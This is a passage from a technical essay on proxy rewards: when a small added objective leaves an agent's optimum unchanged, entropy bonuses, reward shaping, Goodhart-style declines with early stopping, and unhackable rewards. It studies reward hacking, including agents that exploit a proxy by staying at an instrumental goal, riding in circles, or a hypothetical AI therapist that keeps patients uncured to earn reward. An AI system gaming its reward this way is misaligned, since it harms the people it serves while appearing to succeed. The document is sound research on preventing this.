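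The property that protects containment against every suitable V is called a weak sharp minimum in optimisation theory, or a weak sharp maximum here, since the principal maximises U. U has this property if it falls by at least some fixed positive amount per unit of distance from S, as in a linear program. "Weak" means that S may have several members. If U has the property, every V that satisfies Friedlander and Tseng's assumptions has a positive threshold.

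The paper also proves a partial converse. Suppose the choice set has flat sides, S is bounded, and U is smooth but lacks this property. Then there is some point such that containment fails at every positive weight when V is minus the squared distance from that point. The restriction to flat sides matters, because the paper constructs a set with infinitely many sides in which U lacks the property but every V of this form has a positive threshold.

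When containment fails, the rate at which U falls away from S still limits how far the agent's choice can be from S. If U falls at least in proportion to the distance from S raised to a power γ greater than 1, then for small weights ε that distance is at most proportional to ε^(1/(γ − 1)). A quadratic peak gives a distance proportional to ε, and a flatter peak allows a larger one. With U = −x⁴ and V = x, a weight of 0.004 on V moves the optimum by 0.1 but lowers U by only 0.0001.

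Computing the threshold requires solving both the principal's problem and the selection problem. Friedlander and Tseng did this for 26 linear programs, using a V that favours options with small coordinates and tends to produce many zeros. The thresholds ranged from about 0.0000014 to 0.99, and a weight of 0.0001 would have been safe in 85 per cent of cases. In one program with 1,000 variables, adding V at half the threshold cut the number of non-zero variables from 997 to 102 and left the value of the original objective unchanged, to within the solver's accuracy. If solving both problems takes too much computation, they suggest lowering the weight repeatedly until the solution stops changing. The weight is then likely, but not certain, to be below the threshold.

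### An entropy bonus

Reinforcement learning offers a common example of an added objective without a positive threshold. Researchers often reward a system for the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over its actions. According to *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the purpose is to encourage exploration and produce smoother behaviour. If p(a) is the probability of action a, the entropy is

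H = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

with natural logarithms. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The weight on H usually has the name temperature and the symbol τ, so for a single decision the agent maximises Σ p(a)U(a) + τH.

The choice set here contains all lotteries over a finite list of actions. Allowing lotteries didn't change the threshold when V was an expected value. Entropy is different because it depends on the probabilities themselves, not on the actions' outcomes.

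At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must leave W unchanged to first order. This requires U(a) − τ log p(a) to be the same for all actions, so p(a) is proportional to exp(U(a)/τ). The exponential is never zero, so every suboptimal action keeps some probability. With τ = 0.1 and two actions whose U values differ by 1, the agent takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about once in 22,000 decisions.

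The reason is the same as for √x. If the agent moves a tiny probability q to an action with a gap g, the principal loses gq, but entropy rises by about q log(1/q). The ratio of loss to gain, g/log(1/q), goes to zero with q, although very slowly. Friedlander and colleagues point out that the slopes of the entropy function grow without limit near the corners of this choice set, so containment never holds.

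At temperature τ = 0.1, the agent rarely chooses a single rival action that falls short of the best by 1, but with a million such actions it chooses one of them about 98 per cent of the time. Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this kind of policy may be unsafe because it gives a non-negligible probability even to terrible actions.

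They show that the slope of the added term at zero probability determines whether the agent can drop suboptimal actions. If the slope is infinite, as with Shannon entropy, every action keeps some probability. If it is finite, the agent can drop suboptimal actions when the weight is small. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) uses a bonus with a finite slope, ½Σ p(a)(1 − p(a)), so our formula for a curved V applies. Shifting probability from the best action to a rival loses the gap in value between them, per unit of probability, while the bonus initially rises at a rate of 1. The threshold weight therefore equals the gap. With a million rivals, each at a gap of 1, and a weight of 0.1, this agent always takes the best action.

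*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) shows that a Shannon entropy bonus also leaves every action with a positive probability in tasks with many successive decisions. The principal's loss still falls very fast as the temperature τ drops. Apart from slower-changing factors, it shrinks like e^(−Δ/τ), where Δ is a positive number that depends on the task. Müller and Cayci prove that no faster rate is possible in general.

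### Regret without containment

The principal's loss obeys a simple limit whether or not containment holds. Let x be an option that is optimal under W and x* one that is optimal under U. Since x does at least as well as x* under W,

U(x) + εV(x) ≥ U(x*) + εV(x*),

and rearranging gives

U(x*) − U(x) ≤ ε(V(x) − V(x*)).

The regret is therefore at most ε times the V that the agent gains by leaving the principal's optimum. Müller and Cayci use this argument for their entropy term and note that it works for other added terms too. The argument does not require the choice set to be convex or the utilities to be continuous. If the agent's choice falls short of the highest W, the bound increases by the shortfall.

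The table compares the bound with the actual regret at a weight of 0.1.

| Problem | V gained | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, U = −x² and V = x | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| U = −x and V = √x | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Disc, V = x₂ | 0.0995 | 0.010 | 0.0050 |
| Polygon with 100 sides, V = x₂ | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0.0079 |
| Entropy, one rival with a gap of 1 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.000045 |
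| Entropy, a million rivals with a gap of 1 | 13.6 | 1.36 | 0.98 |

In the heating and disc examples, the agent's gain in V is itself roughly proportional to ε, so the regret falls with the square of ε. Making ε ten times smaller makes the regret about a hundred times smaller. When V is minus the squared distance from the origin, González-Sanz and Nutz tighten the bound by subtracting ε times the squared distance between x and x*. In their example with x between 0 and 1, the tighter bound equals the actual regret.

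To use the bound before the agent has chosen, the principal needs an upper limit on V. On the disc, V is at most 1, so the regret at a weight of 0.1 is at most 0.1. This is twenty times the actual loss but may be good enough. With a million rivals, the entropy can be as high as 13.8, and the resulting bound of 1.38 is useless because no action can lose the principal more than 1.

If V has no upper limit, the bound may be useless at every weight, as in the earlier example where the agent could always find a worthless option with a higher V.

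An unbounded V does no such damage if U eventually falls fast enough to outweigh it. Suppose that at some weight ε₀ the proxy U + ε₀V never exceeds a number M, and let B be its value at x*. For a smaller weight ε, write t = ε/ε₀. Then W is a weighted average, (1 − t)U + t(U + ε₀V), and comparing x with x* as before gives

U(x*) − U(x) ≤ t(M − B)/(1 − t).

In the heating example, V has no upper limit if the dial has none. But at a weight of 1 the proxy never exceeds 1/4, and B is zero, so at a weight of 0.1 the principal loses at most 0.028. Mangasarian and Meyer use the same safeguard when they require U + εV to have an upper bound for some positive weight.

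A theorem of Claude Berge's also describes the optimal options themselves. *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping* (2026) states it for objectives and choice sets that vary continuously. It applies here if the choice set is closed and bounded and U and V are continuous. Then, for any distance, however small, every option optimal under W lies within that distance of S if the weight is small enough.

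Berge's theorem guarantees that the agent's choice is close to one of the principal's optimal choices when the weight is small, but not that it is optimal itself. On the disc, the agent's choice is about ε away from (1, 0), so it approaches that point as ε shrinks but never equals it while ε is positive. The theorem also doesn't specify how small the weight must be. With the entropy bonus and a million rival actions, the agent takes a suboptimal action 98 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and about 0.2 per cent of the time at 0.05.

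## Sequential decisions: why a small change in reward can change the best policy

An agent often makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which it makes the next. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on anything that happened earlier. At every step the agent receives a reward, a number that depends on the state and sometimes on the action.

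A policy here gives the probability of each action in each state, and U is its total or average reward under the principal's true reward function. If a proxy adds ε times some extra reward at every step, the agent again maximises W = U + εV, where V is the total or average of that extra reward. A total over endlessly many steps can be infinite, so researchers often multiply a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

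### Why a threshold exists

Even with finitely many states and actions there are infinitely many policies, because the probabilities can vary continuously. Containment still has a positive threshold weight. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, provide the geometry that explains this. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

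η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t).

Let η(s, a) be the discounted frequency with which a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's total reward is the sum of η(s, a) times the reward for taking action a in state s, so it is linear in these frequencies. A set of frequencies is achievable if none is negative and if, for every state, the frequencies of its actions add up to the probability of starting there plus γ times the frequency of transitions into it. These conditions are linear, so the achievable frequencies form a polytope, and finding the best policy is a linear program.

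The corners of this polytope come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. To prove this, Karwowski and colleagues start with a policy that randomises and split off a deterministic policy that uses only actions the original uses. They give the deterministic policy as much weight as possible, which leaves a remainder with fewer actions to randomise over. Repeating this step expresses any policy's frequencies as a weighted average of the frequencies of deterministic policies. The threshold therefore depends only on these finitely many corners, as it did for lotteries and the hexagon.

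With |S| states and |A| actions, however, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies. The largest grid in the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues has 14 × 14 squares and five actions, which gives 5^196, or about 10^137. But the totals of all these policies depend on only 980 rewards, so, as with the twenty yes-or-no decisions earlier, we can't work out how small the threshold is from the number of options alone.

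A small change in reward can matter more when rewards arrive at different times. Suppose an agent must choose between a left path, which gives a reward of 1 after 50 steps and nothing afterwards, and a right path, which is worthless to the principal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left path is worth 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Now suppose the proxy adds a reward of ε at every step on the right path, starting immediately. These rewards add up to ε/(1 − 0.9) = 10ε, so the agent goes right if ε is above about 0.0005. A bonus of one thousandth of the principal's only reward is therefore enough, because the agent receives it immediately and at every step, while the principal's reward comes once, after 50 steps.

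As with the travel agent's bookings, the best policy typically stays the same over a range of rewards and then changes abruptly. This change doesn't necessarily harm the principal. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that when several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only best action. That action was already among the best under the original reward, so containment still holds.

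### Means mistaken for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example of a more harmful kind of jump. The states are the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, with true rewards of 0, −1 and M respectively, where M is large. In the common state and at the instrumental goal, the agent can choose to stay or move. A move from the common state succeeds only with a small probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A move from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The agent maximises its long-run average reward.

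The principal wants the agent to move whenever it can. The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1 but is the only way to reach the state with reward M. Marklund and colleagues consider a proxy that is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20 instead of −1. If p = 0.01 and M = 100, the proxy gives 0 in the common state, 5 at the instrumental goal and 100 in the third state. An agent that always moves spends 1/(1 + 2p) of its time in the common state and p/(1 + 2p) in each of the other two.

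| Policy | Time in the common state, instrumental goal and terminal goal | True average reward | Proxy average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 98.04%, 0.98%, 0.98% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the instrumental goal and stay there | 0%, 100%, 0% | −1 | 5 |

The agent goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, which is the worst possible policy for the principal. Under the proxy, each visit to the terminal goal gives twenty times as much reward as a visit to the instrumental goal, but it also requires the agent to spend about a hundred steps in the common state.

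We can calculate the threshold exactly. Let V be the share of time at the instrumental goal, so that ε is the amount the proxy adds to the reward there. Going from "always move" to "stay at the instrumental goal" lowers U by (1 + p + pM)/(1 + 2p) and raises V by (1 + p)/(1 + 2p). The threshold is the ratio of the two,

ε* = 1 + pM/(1 + p),

which is 1.99 for these numbers. The M/20 proxy adds 6, three times as much.

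The size of an error in the reward should be compared with the differences in what whole policies can achieve, rather than with the largest reward. In this example, an addition of 2 is 2 per cent of the largest reward, which is 100. If M were 10,000 and p were 0.0001, it would be only 0.02 per cent, yet the threshold would still be about 2. The best average reward would also hardly change, because the agent would earn a hundred times more per visit but visit a hundred times less often. The best and worst policies differ by only about 2, however large M is, as long as pM stays near 1.

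The general bound on regret from the previous section still applies, but just above the threshold it allows a loss of 1.99 × 0.99 = 1.97, which is the entire difference between the best policy and the worst. With discounting, an extra reward between 0 and δ at each step can add up to δ/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 an error of 0.01 per step could reduce the principal's return by as much as 1.

The agent's best policy also depends on how patient it is. Suppose that the principal and the agent both discount future rewards, and the agent starts in the common state. At a discount factor γ of 0.95, the agent still always moves, as the principal wants, but from about 0.959 up to 1 it stays at the instrumental goal. In any finite Markov decision process, the best policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, as David Blackwell established in 1962. The total reward of each deterministic policy is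 a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either always equal or equal at only finitely many values of γ, and there are finitely many policies, so there is a last value below 1 at which the best policy changes. A policy that is optimal for every discount factor above that value is called Blackwell optimal. This is the same finite-set effect that produces the threshold weight, with 1 − γ as the small number.

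### How a learned reward acquires this error

Marklund and colleagues argue that people easily produce errors like the M/20 proxy when they reward progress towards a goal. Their general version uses the value of a state, which is the reward the principal can expect from that state onwards, relative to the long-run average, under the best policy. With p = 0.01, M = 100 and the common state's value set to zero, the instrumental goal has a value of 97.1 and the terminal goal 99.0. The instrumental goal's value is high because M is one step away.

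A proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, up to a positive affine transformation, it equals

(1 − β) · reward + β · value,

with β above 0 and at most 1. At β = 0.03 the three proxy rewards are 0, 1.94 and 99.97. Staying at the instrumental goal then earns 1.94 per step, while always moving earns 1.00. The threshold for β is about 0.020.

The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues concerns this example with different values of M and p. For any positive minimum degree of conflation β₀, if M is large enough and p small enough, every policy that maximises the average of a proxy with at least that degree of conflation has a true average reward of −1. The proof uses p < β₀/3 and M > 9/β₀². For β₀ = 0.03 this means p < 0.01 and M > 10,000, although by our numbers the failure can already occur at M = 100. The theorem rules out a single positive β that is safe for all values of M and p,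 but each environment could still have its own positive threshold.

A common way of learning rewards can produce the extreme case, β = 1. People compare short recordings of behaviour, and the learning method assumes that they choose according to the rewards within each recording. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider the value of the state where the recording ends. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, an agent trained on this learned reward has a true average reward of −1 whenever M exceeds (1 + p + p²)/(1 − p²), which is about 1.01 for p = 0.01. With longer recordings, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes an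 alternative method that includes the value of the final state in its model of people's choices and learns reward and value separately.

The evidence from more realistic systems is suggestive. Marklund and colleagues cite 2018 experiments in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari video games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key, and the trained agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. It earns proxy reward for each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion, but a cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the therapist might keep prompting short periods of abstention without ever extending them. The three-state example is fragile because the agent can't often revisit the high-reward state but can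 easily return to a state that leads there, and both of these cases share those features. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings.

### Low average error

Someone who tests a learned reward on data could easily miss the problem. Suppose the data come from the principal's best policy in the three-state example. The M/20 proxy is wrong by 6 at the instrumental goal and correct elsewhere, and only 0.98 per cent of the data come from there. The average error is therefore 0.059, on rewards that range from −1 to 100. Yet an agent that maximises this proxy causes the largest possible regret.

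A test that covered the three states equally would give an average error of 2, still only about 2 per cent of the range. An average error depends on how often each state appears in the data, but the harm depends on how often the agent visits each state, which it chooses after seeing the proxy. To guarantee a good result, the test would need to compare the error with the differences between policies, including policies that rarely or never occur in the data.

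An agent that is still learning may be partly protected from errors in the reward for outputs it rarely produces. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that, for single choices rather than sequences, wrong rewards for outputs with a very low initial probability hardly affect training over a fixed time. But the proof requires this initial probability to shrink exponentially as training gets longer, so it gives no assurance about an agent that trains until it maximizes its reward.

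### Additions that cancel out

Designers often have good reason to reward progress, because an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to discover what to do. Adding intermediate rewards to help it learn is called reward shaping, and some versions don't change the best policy, whatever weight the added rewards are given.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. A simplified example shows why. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One move towards the goal and one back then earns 3 − 2 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough can earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

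The remedy is to charge for moving away what the agent earned for moving closer. Ng and colleagues assign a potential Φ(s) to each state s and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent goes from s to s′. Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and the sum is −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on the starting state, so V is one of the constant objectives that preserve containment at every weight. However large Φ is, a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is nearly optimal under the true one.

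The same method fixes the three-state example if each state's potential is its value. With average rewards there is no discounting, so the agent receives an extra 97.1 for going from the common state to the instrumental goal, 2.0 for going on to the terminal goal, and −99.0 for returning. These add up to zero, apart from rounding, and the agent receives nothing extra for staying at the instrumental goal. It therefore gets the same hint about which states are promising as it would from the conflated proxy, but it can't accumulate extra reward by staying there or repeating the cycle. Ng and colleagues' result suggests using an estimate of the value function as the potential, because a good estimate makes learning easy. A bad potential can still slow learning, as Parr (2024) points out in *Shaping*, but it doesn't change the optimal policy.

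Additions of any other form lack this guarantee. According to Ng and colleagues, they may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment, and Parr states that every such addition changes the optimal policy in some Markov decision process. Without discounting, potential-based additions sum to zero around every loop of states, but if another addition has a positive sum around some loop, one can construct an environment in which the agent does best by going round that loop forever.

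Other additions to the reward can still be safe in a particular environment. Some are safe only at a small enough weight, while others, like Kosoy's change to what follows an untaken action, are safe at any weight. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result of Ng and colleagues by describing all reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. Designers need to know the environment to use this wider set, and can otherwise rely only on potentials.

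### The angle between two rewards

Shaping can change a reward enormously without changing any decision, so a useful measure of the distance between two rewards has to ignore it. Karwowski and colleagues treat a reward as a list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action, which makes it an arrow in the same space as the polytope. The polytope is flat in some directions of this space because the frequencies have to satisfy one equation per state. Only the part of the arrow parallel to the polytope affects the ranking of policies, and the part at right angles to the polytope consists exactly of potential-based shaping. Karwowski and colleagues remove that part from both rewards and measure the angle between the remaining arrows. This angle doesn't depend on the units of either reward, and it is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way.

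Their central theorem compares two policies, A and B. Write W(A) and W(B) for their total proxy rewards, d for the distance between their frequencies, and L for the length of the proxy's arrow after the removal. Some true reward within an angle θ of the proxy ranks A strictly above B if and only if

(W(B) − W(A)) / d < L · sin θ.

If the proxy reward rises steeply from A to B, no true reward within that angle can favour A.

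The theorem also gives the largest angle by which a proxy's direction can differ from the true reward's before containment can fail. To find it, we exchange the roles of the two rewards and let B be the principal's only optimal corner. The sine of this angle is the slowest fall in U per unit of distance from B, divided by the length of the true reward's arrow. In the hexagon this ratio was 0.5, which gives an angle of 30 degrees. This matches the 30 degrees on either side of the true reward's direction for which its corner is best.

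In the three-state example with p = 0.01 and M = 100, the safe angle is just under 1 degree if we measure frequencies as shares of time. The M/20 proxy is about 3 degrees from the true reward. The polytope is so flat that even this small difference makes the agent choose the worst corner instead of the best.

### When to stop optimising

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For proxy rewards, it implies that true performance first improves with training and later declines. Karwowski and colleagues explain this with an agent that always changes its frequencies in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the rewards is less than 90 degrees and the agent starts inside the polytope, true reward must rise at first. When the agent reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that side,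 and true reward may start to fall.

The three-state example with the M/20 proxy follows this path. An agent that starts by tossing a coin between staying and moving has a true average reward of 0.48. It first learns to leave the instrumental goal immediately, then to leave the common state whenever possible, which raises the true average to 0.97. The proxy still rises along the edge from there to the instrumental goal, but the true average falls to −1.

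To avoid the fall, Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping as soon as the proxy gained per unit of distance drops below L · sin θ, where θ is an upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward. In our example, the proxy gains about 43 per unit of distance on the way to the best corner, but only 2.8 on the edge after it. If θ is set to the actual angle, 3.04 degrees, the stopping value is 4.2, so the agent stops at the best policy. The same happens with any larger limit up to about 32 degrees. If the designer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 2 degrees, the stopping value would be just below 2.8 and the agent would continue to the worst policy.

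If the gain per unit of distance keeps falling during training, the rule in general guarantees only that the policy at the stopping point has the highest worst-case reward of any policy on the path, where the worst case is taken over all possible true rewards within the angle θ. Training for longer might have been better under the actual true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such declines are in simulated grids, grids with a cliff, randomly generated decision processes and branching trees. They drew pairs of random rewards, took one as the true reward R₀ and the other as R₁, and formed proxies as weighted averages (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁. They also varied the discount factor, the share of rewards set to zero and how strongly the agent optimised the proxy. This gave 30,400 data points, and true performance fell after an initial rise in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. An agent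 can also improve steadily and still end at a policy that is not optimal for the principal, so this figure doesn't estimate how often containment fails.

In further simulations, the decline tended to increase with the angle (a correlation of 0.29) and slightly with the agent's patience (0.07). The number of states made no significant difference, even though it determines how many policies the agent can choose from. This suggests that having many policies does not by itself make a proxy more harmful, at least when the rewards are random. The three-state example was designed to be fragile, and random environments may rarely resemble it.

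Early stopping prevented the decline in every case, but agents lost on average about 10 per cent of the true reward in the randomly generated decision processes and about 44 per cent in the grids with a cliff. In the random processes the median loss was only about 0.1 per cent, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the lost reward. Losses tended to be smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. They also suggest using it to decide when to collect more information about the true reward, so that training can resume with a better proxy and a smaller θ.

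## One proxy for many decisions: why lotteries remove the margin

A threshold weight applies to one choice set. An agent employed for years will choose from many sets, most of which nobody can list in advance, so its principal would like one weight on V that is safe in all of them. Such a weight exists if the options are sure outcomes, but almost never if they can be any lotteries over those outcomes.

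### Choices among sure outcomes

Suppose that every outcome is certain and that any selection of outcomes may turn up as a choice set. Containment holds in all of these sets exactly when W preserves the principal's strict preferences:

if U(x) > U(y), then W(x) > W(y).

This condition is sufficient. Suppose option x is optimal under W in any given choice set. If another option y had a higher U, it would also have a higher W, so x would not be optimal under W. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, the principal prefers some outcome x to some outcome y even though W(y) is at least as high as W(x). When the agent chooses between only these two, y is optimal under W but not under U.

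It is therefore enough to check pairs. For a pair in which the principal prefers x, the condition can fail only if V(y) is higher than V(x), and it then fails as soon as ε reaches

(U(x) − U(y)) / (V(y) − V(x)).

With finitely many outcomes, there are finitely many such ratios, all positive, so the smallest is a threshold weight for every choice set. If there are no such pairs, every weight is safe.

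Because trip B may be sold out, the common threshold for the travel agent's four trips is 0.125, the value found earlier for the list without B.

The common threshold is positive, but it can be much lower than the threshold for a single large set, because it depends on the smallest difference in U between neighbouring outcomes anywhere in the ranking. If N values of U are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance that all N − 1 differences between neighbouring values exceed t is (1 − (N − 1)t)^N, so the smallest difference averages 1/(N² − 1). For a million outcomes this is about 10⁻¹², whereas the gap between the best and second-best outcomes averages about 10⁻⁶.

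### Choices among all lotteries

Letting an agent randomise over one fixed list of options did not change the threshold, because the best option on the list was always available. Now suppose the agent may have to choose between any two lotteries over finitely many outcomes. The argument about pairs still applies, with expected utilities in place of utilities. For any lotteries p and q, if U(p) > U(q), then W(p) must exceed W(q).

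This has a drastic consequence. Unless U is constant, W must be a positive affine transformation of U.

The first step of the proof shows that whenever the principal is indifferent between two lotteries, the agent must be indifferent too. Suppose instead that the principal is indifferent between p and q but the agent strictly prefers q. With a small probability t, replace p with the outcome the principal likes best, and with the same probability, replace q with the outcome it likes least. The principal now strictly prefers the modified p, however small t is. But if t is small enough, the changes shift W too little to reverse the agent's preference for q, so containment fails for the modified pair.

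Next, choose the scale of U so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The principal is indifferent between any outcome x and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability U(x) and the worst otherwise. The agent must also be indifferent, so

W(x) = U(x) · W(best) + (1 − U(x)) · W(worst)
= W(worst) + (W(best) − W(worst)) · U(x).

The principal prefers the best outcome to the worst, so W(best) − W(worst) is positive. This makes W a positive affine transformation of U.

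The same result also follows geometrically. The difference between two lotteries is a list of probability changes that sum to zero, and both utilities are linear in these changes. W has to be positive wherever U is positive, which forces it to be zero wherever U is zero. Linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so W is a multiple of U.

Since εV = W − U, V must have the form cU + d. Containment then holds at any weight if c ≥ 0, and at weights below 1/|c| if c is negative. Any other V causes a failure in some pair of lotteries at every positive weight. The agent cannot even use V to break the principal's ties, as it could among sure outcomes. If U is constant, the principal doesn't care what the agent does, and any W is safe.

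### An example near indifference

The principal assigns utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 to three outcomes, a, b and c. The agent gives a weight of 0.01 to a function V that is 1 for b and 0 for a and c. The last row is a lottery that gives c with probability 0.505 and a otherwise.

| Option | U | V | W at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.51 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lottery between a and c | 0.505 | 0 | 0.505 |

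Among the sure outcomes, the agent and the principal could disagree only about b and c, and the threshold ratio for that pair is 0.5. The weight of 0.01 is fifty times smaller. Yet if the agent chooses between b and the lottery, it takes b, while the principal prefers the lottery by 0.005.

More generally, suppose the lottery gives c with probability q. The principal prefers it to b when q is above 0.5, but the agent prefers it only when q is above 0.5 + ε. For any positive ε, some values of q lie between these thresholds, so with any positive weight the agent and principal disagree about some lotteries.

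If q can only be a multiple of 1/100, there is a positive threshold again. The lowest q above 0.5 is then 0.51. The agent prefers that lottery to b when ε is below 0.01 and is indifferent between them when ε is exactly 0.01, so the threshold is 0.01. With multiples of 1/1000, the threshold falls to 0.001.

These thresholds depend on how close a grid point lies to the principal's point of indifference, as well as on the size of the steps. If q must be a multiple of 1/99, the grid is slightly coarser, but the lowest q above 0.5 is 50/99, so the threshold drops to about 0.005.

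The threshold also depends on b being certain. If both options may be lotteries over all three outcomes, with probabilities in hundredths, the threshold falls from 0.01 to 1/198, or about 0.005. The pair that sets this threshold is an even chance of a or c against a lottery that gives b with probability 0.99 and otherwise a. The principal values the even chance at 0.5 and the other lottery at 0.495, but the other lottery is 0.99 higher in V.

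### Unhackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result about unhackable rewards in sequential decisions. A proxy reward is unhackable if it and the principal's reward never rank two policies in a given set in strictly opposite ways. This condition is a little weaker than containment in every pair, because the proxy may rate two policies equally when the principal prefers one. A proxy that gives all policies the same total reward, which Skalse and colleagues call trivial, is therefore unhackable, although it gives the agent no reason to do anything useful.

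Their first theorem covers any set of policies that contains some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in it identically. The set of all stochastic policies, which may randomise in every state, is such a set in any environment with finitely many states and actions.

The proof is simplest for agents that can remember the past. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose an agent tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, then follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the agent's expected total rises steadily under both rewards. Any other policy therefore matches this agent's expected total at exactly one λ under each reward. If the two values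 of λ differ, a coin-tossing agent with λ halfway between them does better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. In the example with three outcomes, b matches the lottery between a and c at 0.5 under U and at 0.51 under W, so the halfway point is 0.505.

An agent that looks only at its current state can't remember an initial coin toss. In a corridor, an agent that tosses a coin once walks to one end, while an agent that tosses it at every step wanders back and forth. For policies that depend only on the current state, Skalse and colleagues use the space of action frequencies from the previous section, where the policies close to a given one fill a small solid region. For each of the two rewards being compared, a flat surface through any point in that region contains the policies with the same total reward. If the two rewards' surfaces differ,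 some policy in the region is better than the given one under one reward and worse under the other. If the surfaces always coincide, the rewards rank all policies either identically or in reverse, and reverse rankings are hackable.

Considering only good policies does not remove the problem. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the highest reward, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies. In the example, we can replace each of the two options with a mixture that gives c with probability 0.98 and the original option otherwise. The mixture with b now has U = 0.99 and W = 0.9902, while the mixture with the lottery has 0.9901 under both. Both mixtures are within 0.01 of the best possible value, and the principal and the agent still disagree about which is better, though the two differ by only 0.0001 under each function.

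Containment in a single choice set is a much weaker condition, because it constrains only the best policies. An agent that can choose any lottery over a, b and c picks c with certainty at every weight below 0.5, as the principal would. But the two utilities are hackable at every positive weight because of pairs such as b and the 0.505 lottery, even though the agent would choose neither if c were available. These pairs matter to a principal if c may be unavailable or training may stop early.

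By contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, every reward function has a non-trivial, unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. To find it, they gradually change the original reward into its negative, which would reverse every strict preference. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a first point at which the ranking changes. Any strict preference lost at that point has become a tie and not yet reversed, so the reward there is unhackable with respect to the original.

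When the options are b and lotteries in hundredths, a weight of 0.01 makes b tie with the lottery that has q = 0.51, so containment fails in that one pair. U and W are still unhackable, because no two options have strictly opposite rankings. Below 0.01, containment holds in every pair, and just above 0.01, U and W become hackable.

The finite theorem needs an added condition that the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one line, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). Suppose the only options are a few lotteries between a and c. A utility can then rank a higher chance of c as better, worse or equally good. Any gradual change from one ranking to its reverse must pass through complete indifference, so there is no non-trivial partner. According to the paper, the omission is minor because few realistic sets of policies are so restricted.

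In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, an Alignment Forum summary of the original paper, Skalse says that the finite theorem is unlikely to be very helpful in practice because it relies on small changes to a given reward. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to find a much simpler proxy that is still safe to optimise. But the utility of an agent with slightly different goals differs from its principal's by just such a small change, so in this case it is important to know that finite sets leave some margin, and how large it is.

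### The decisions an agent will face

Skalse and colleagues conclude from their first theorem that if designers give a system a reward for a narrow task, and we treat that reward as a proxy for people's broader values, the reward and the values will invariably be hackable. One can object that no agent faces every possible choice between lotteries, so a disagreement over some of them may never matter.

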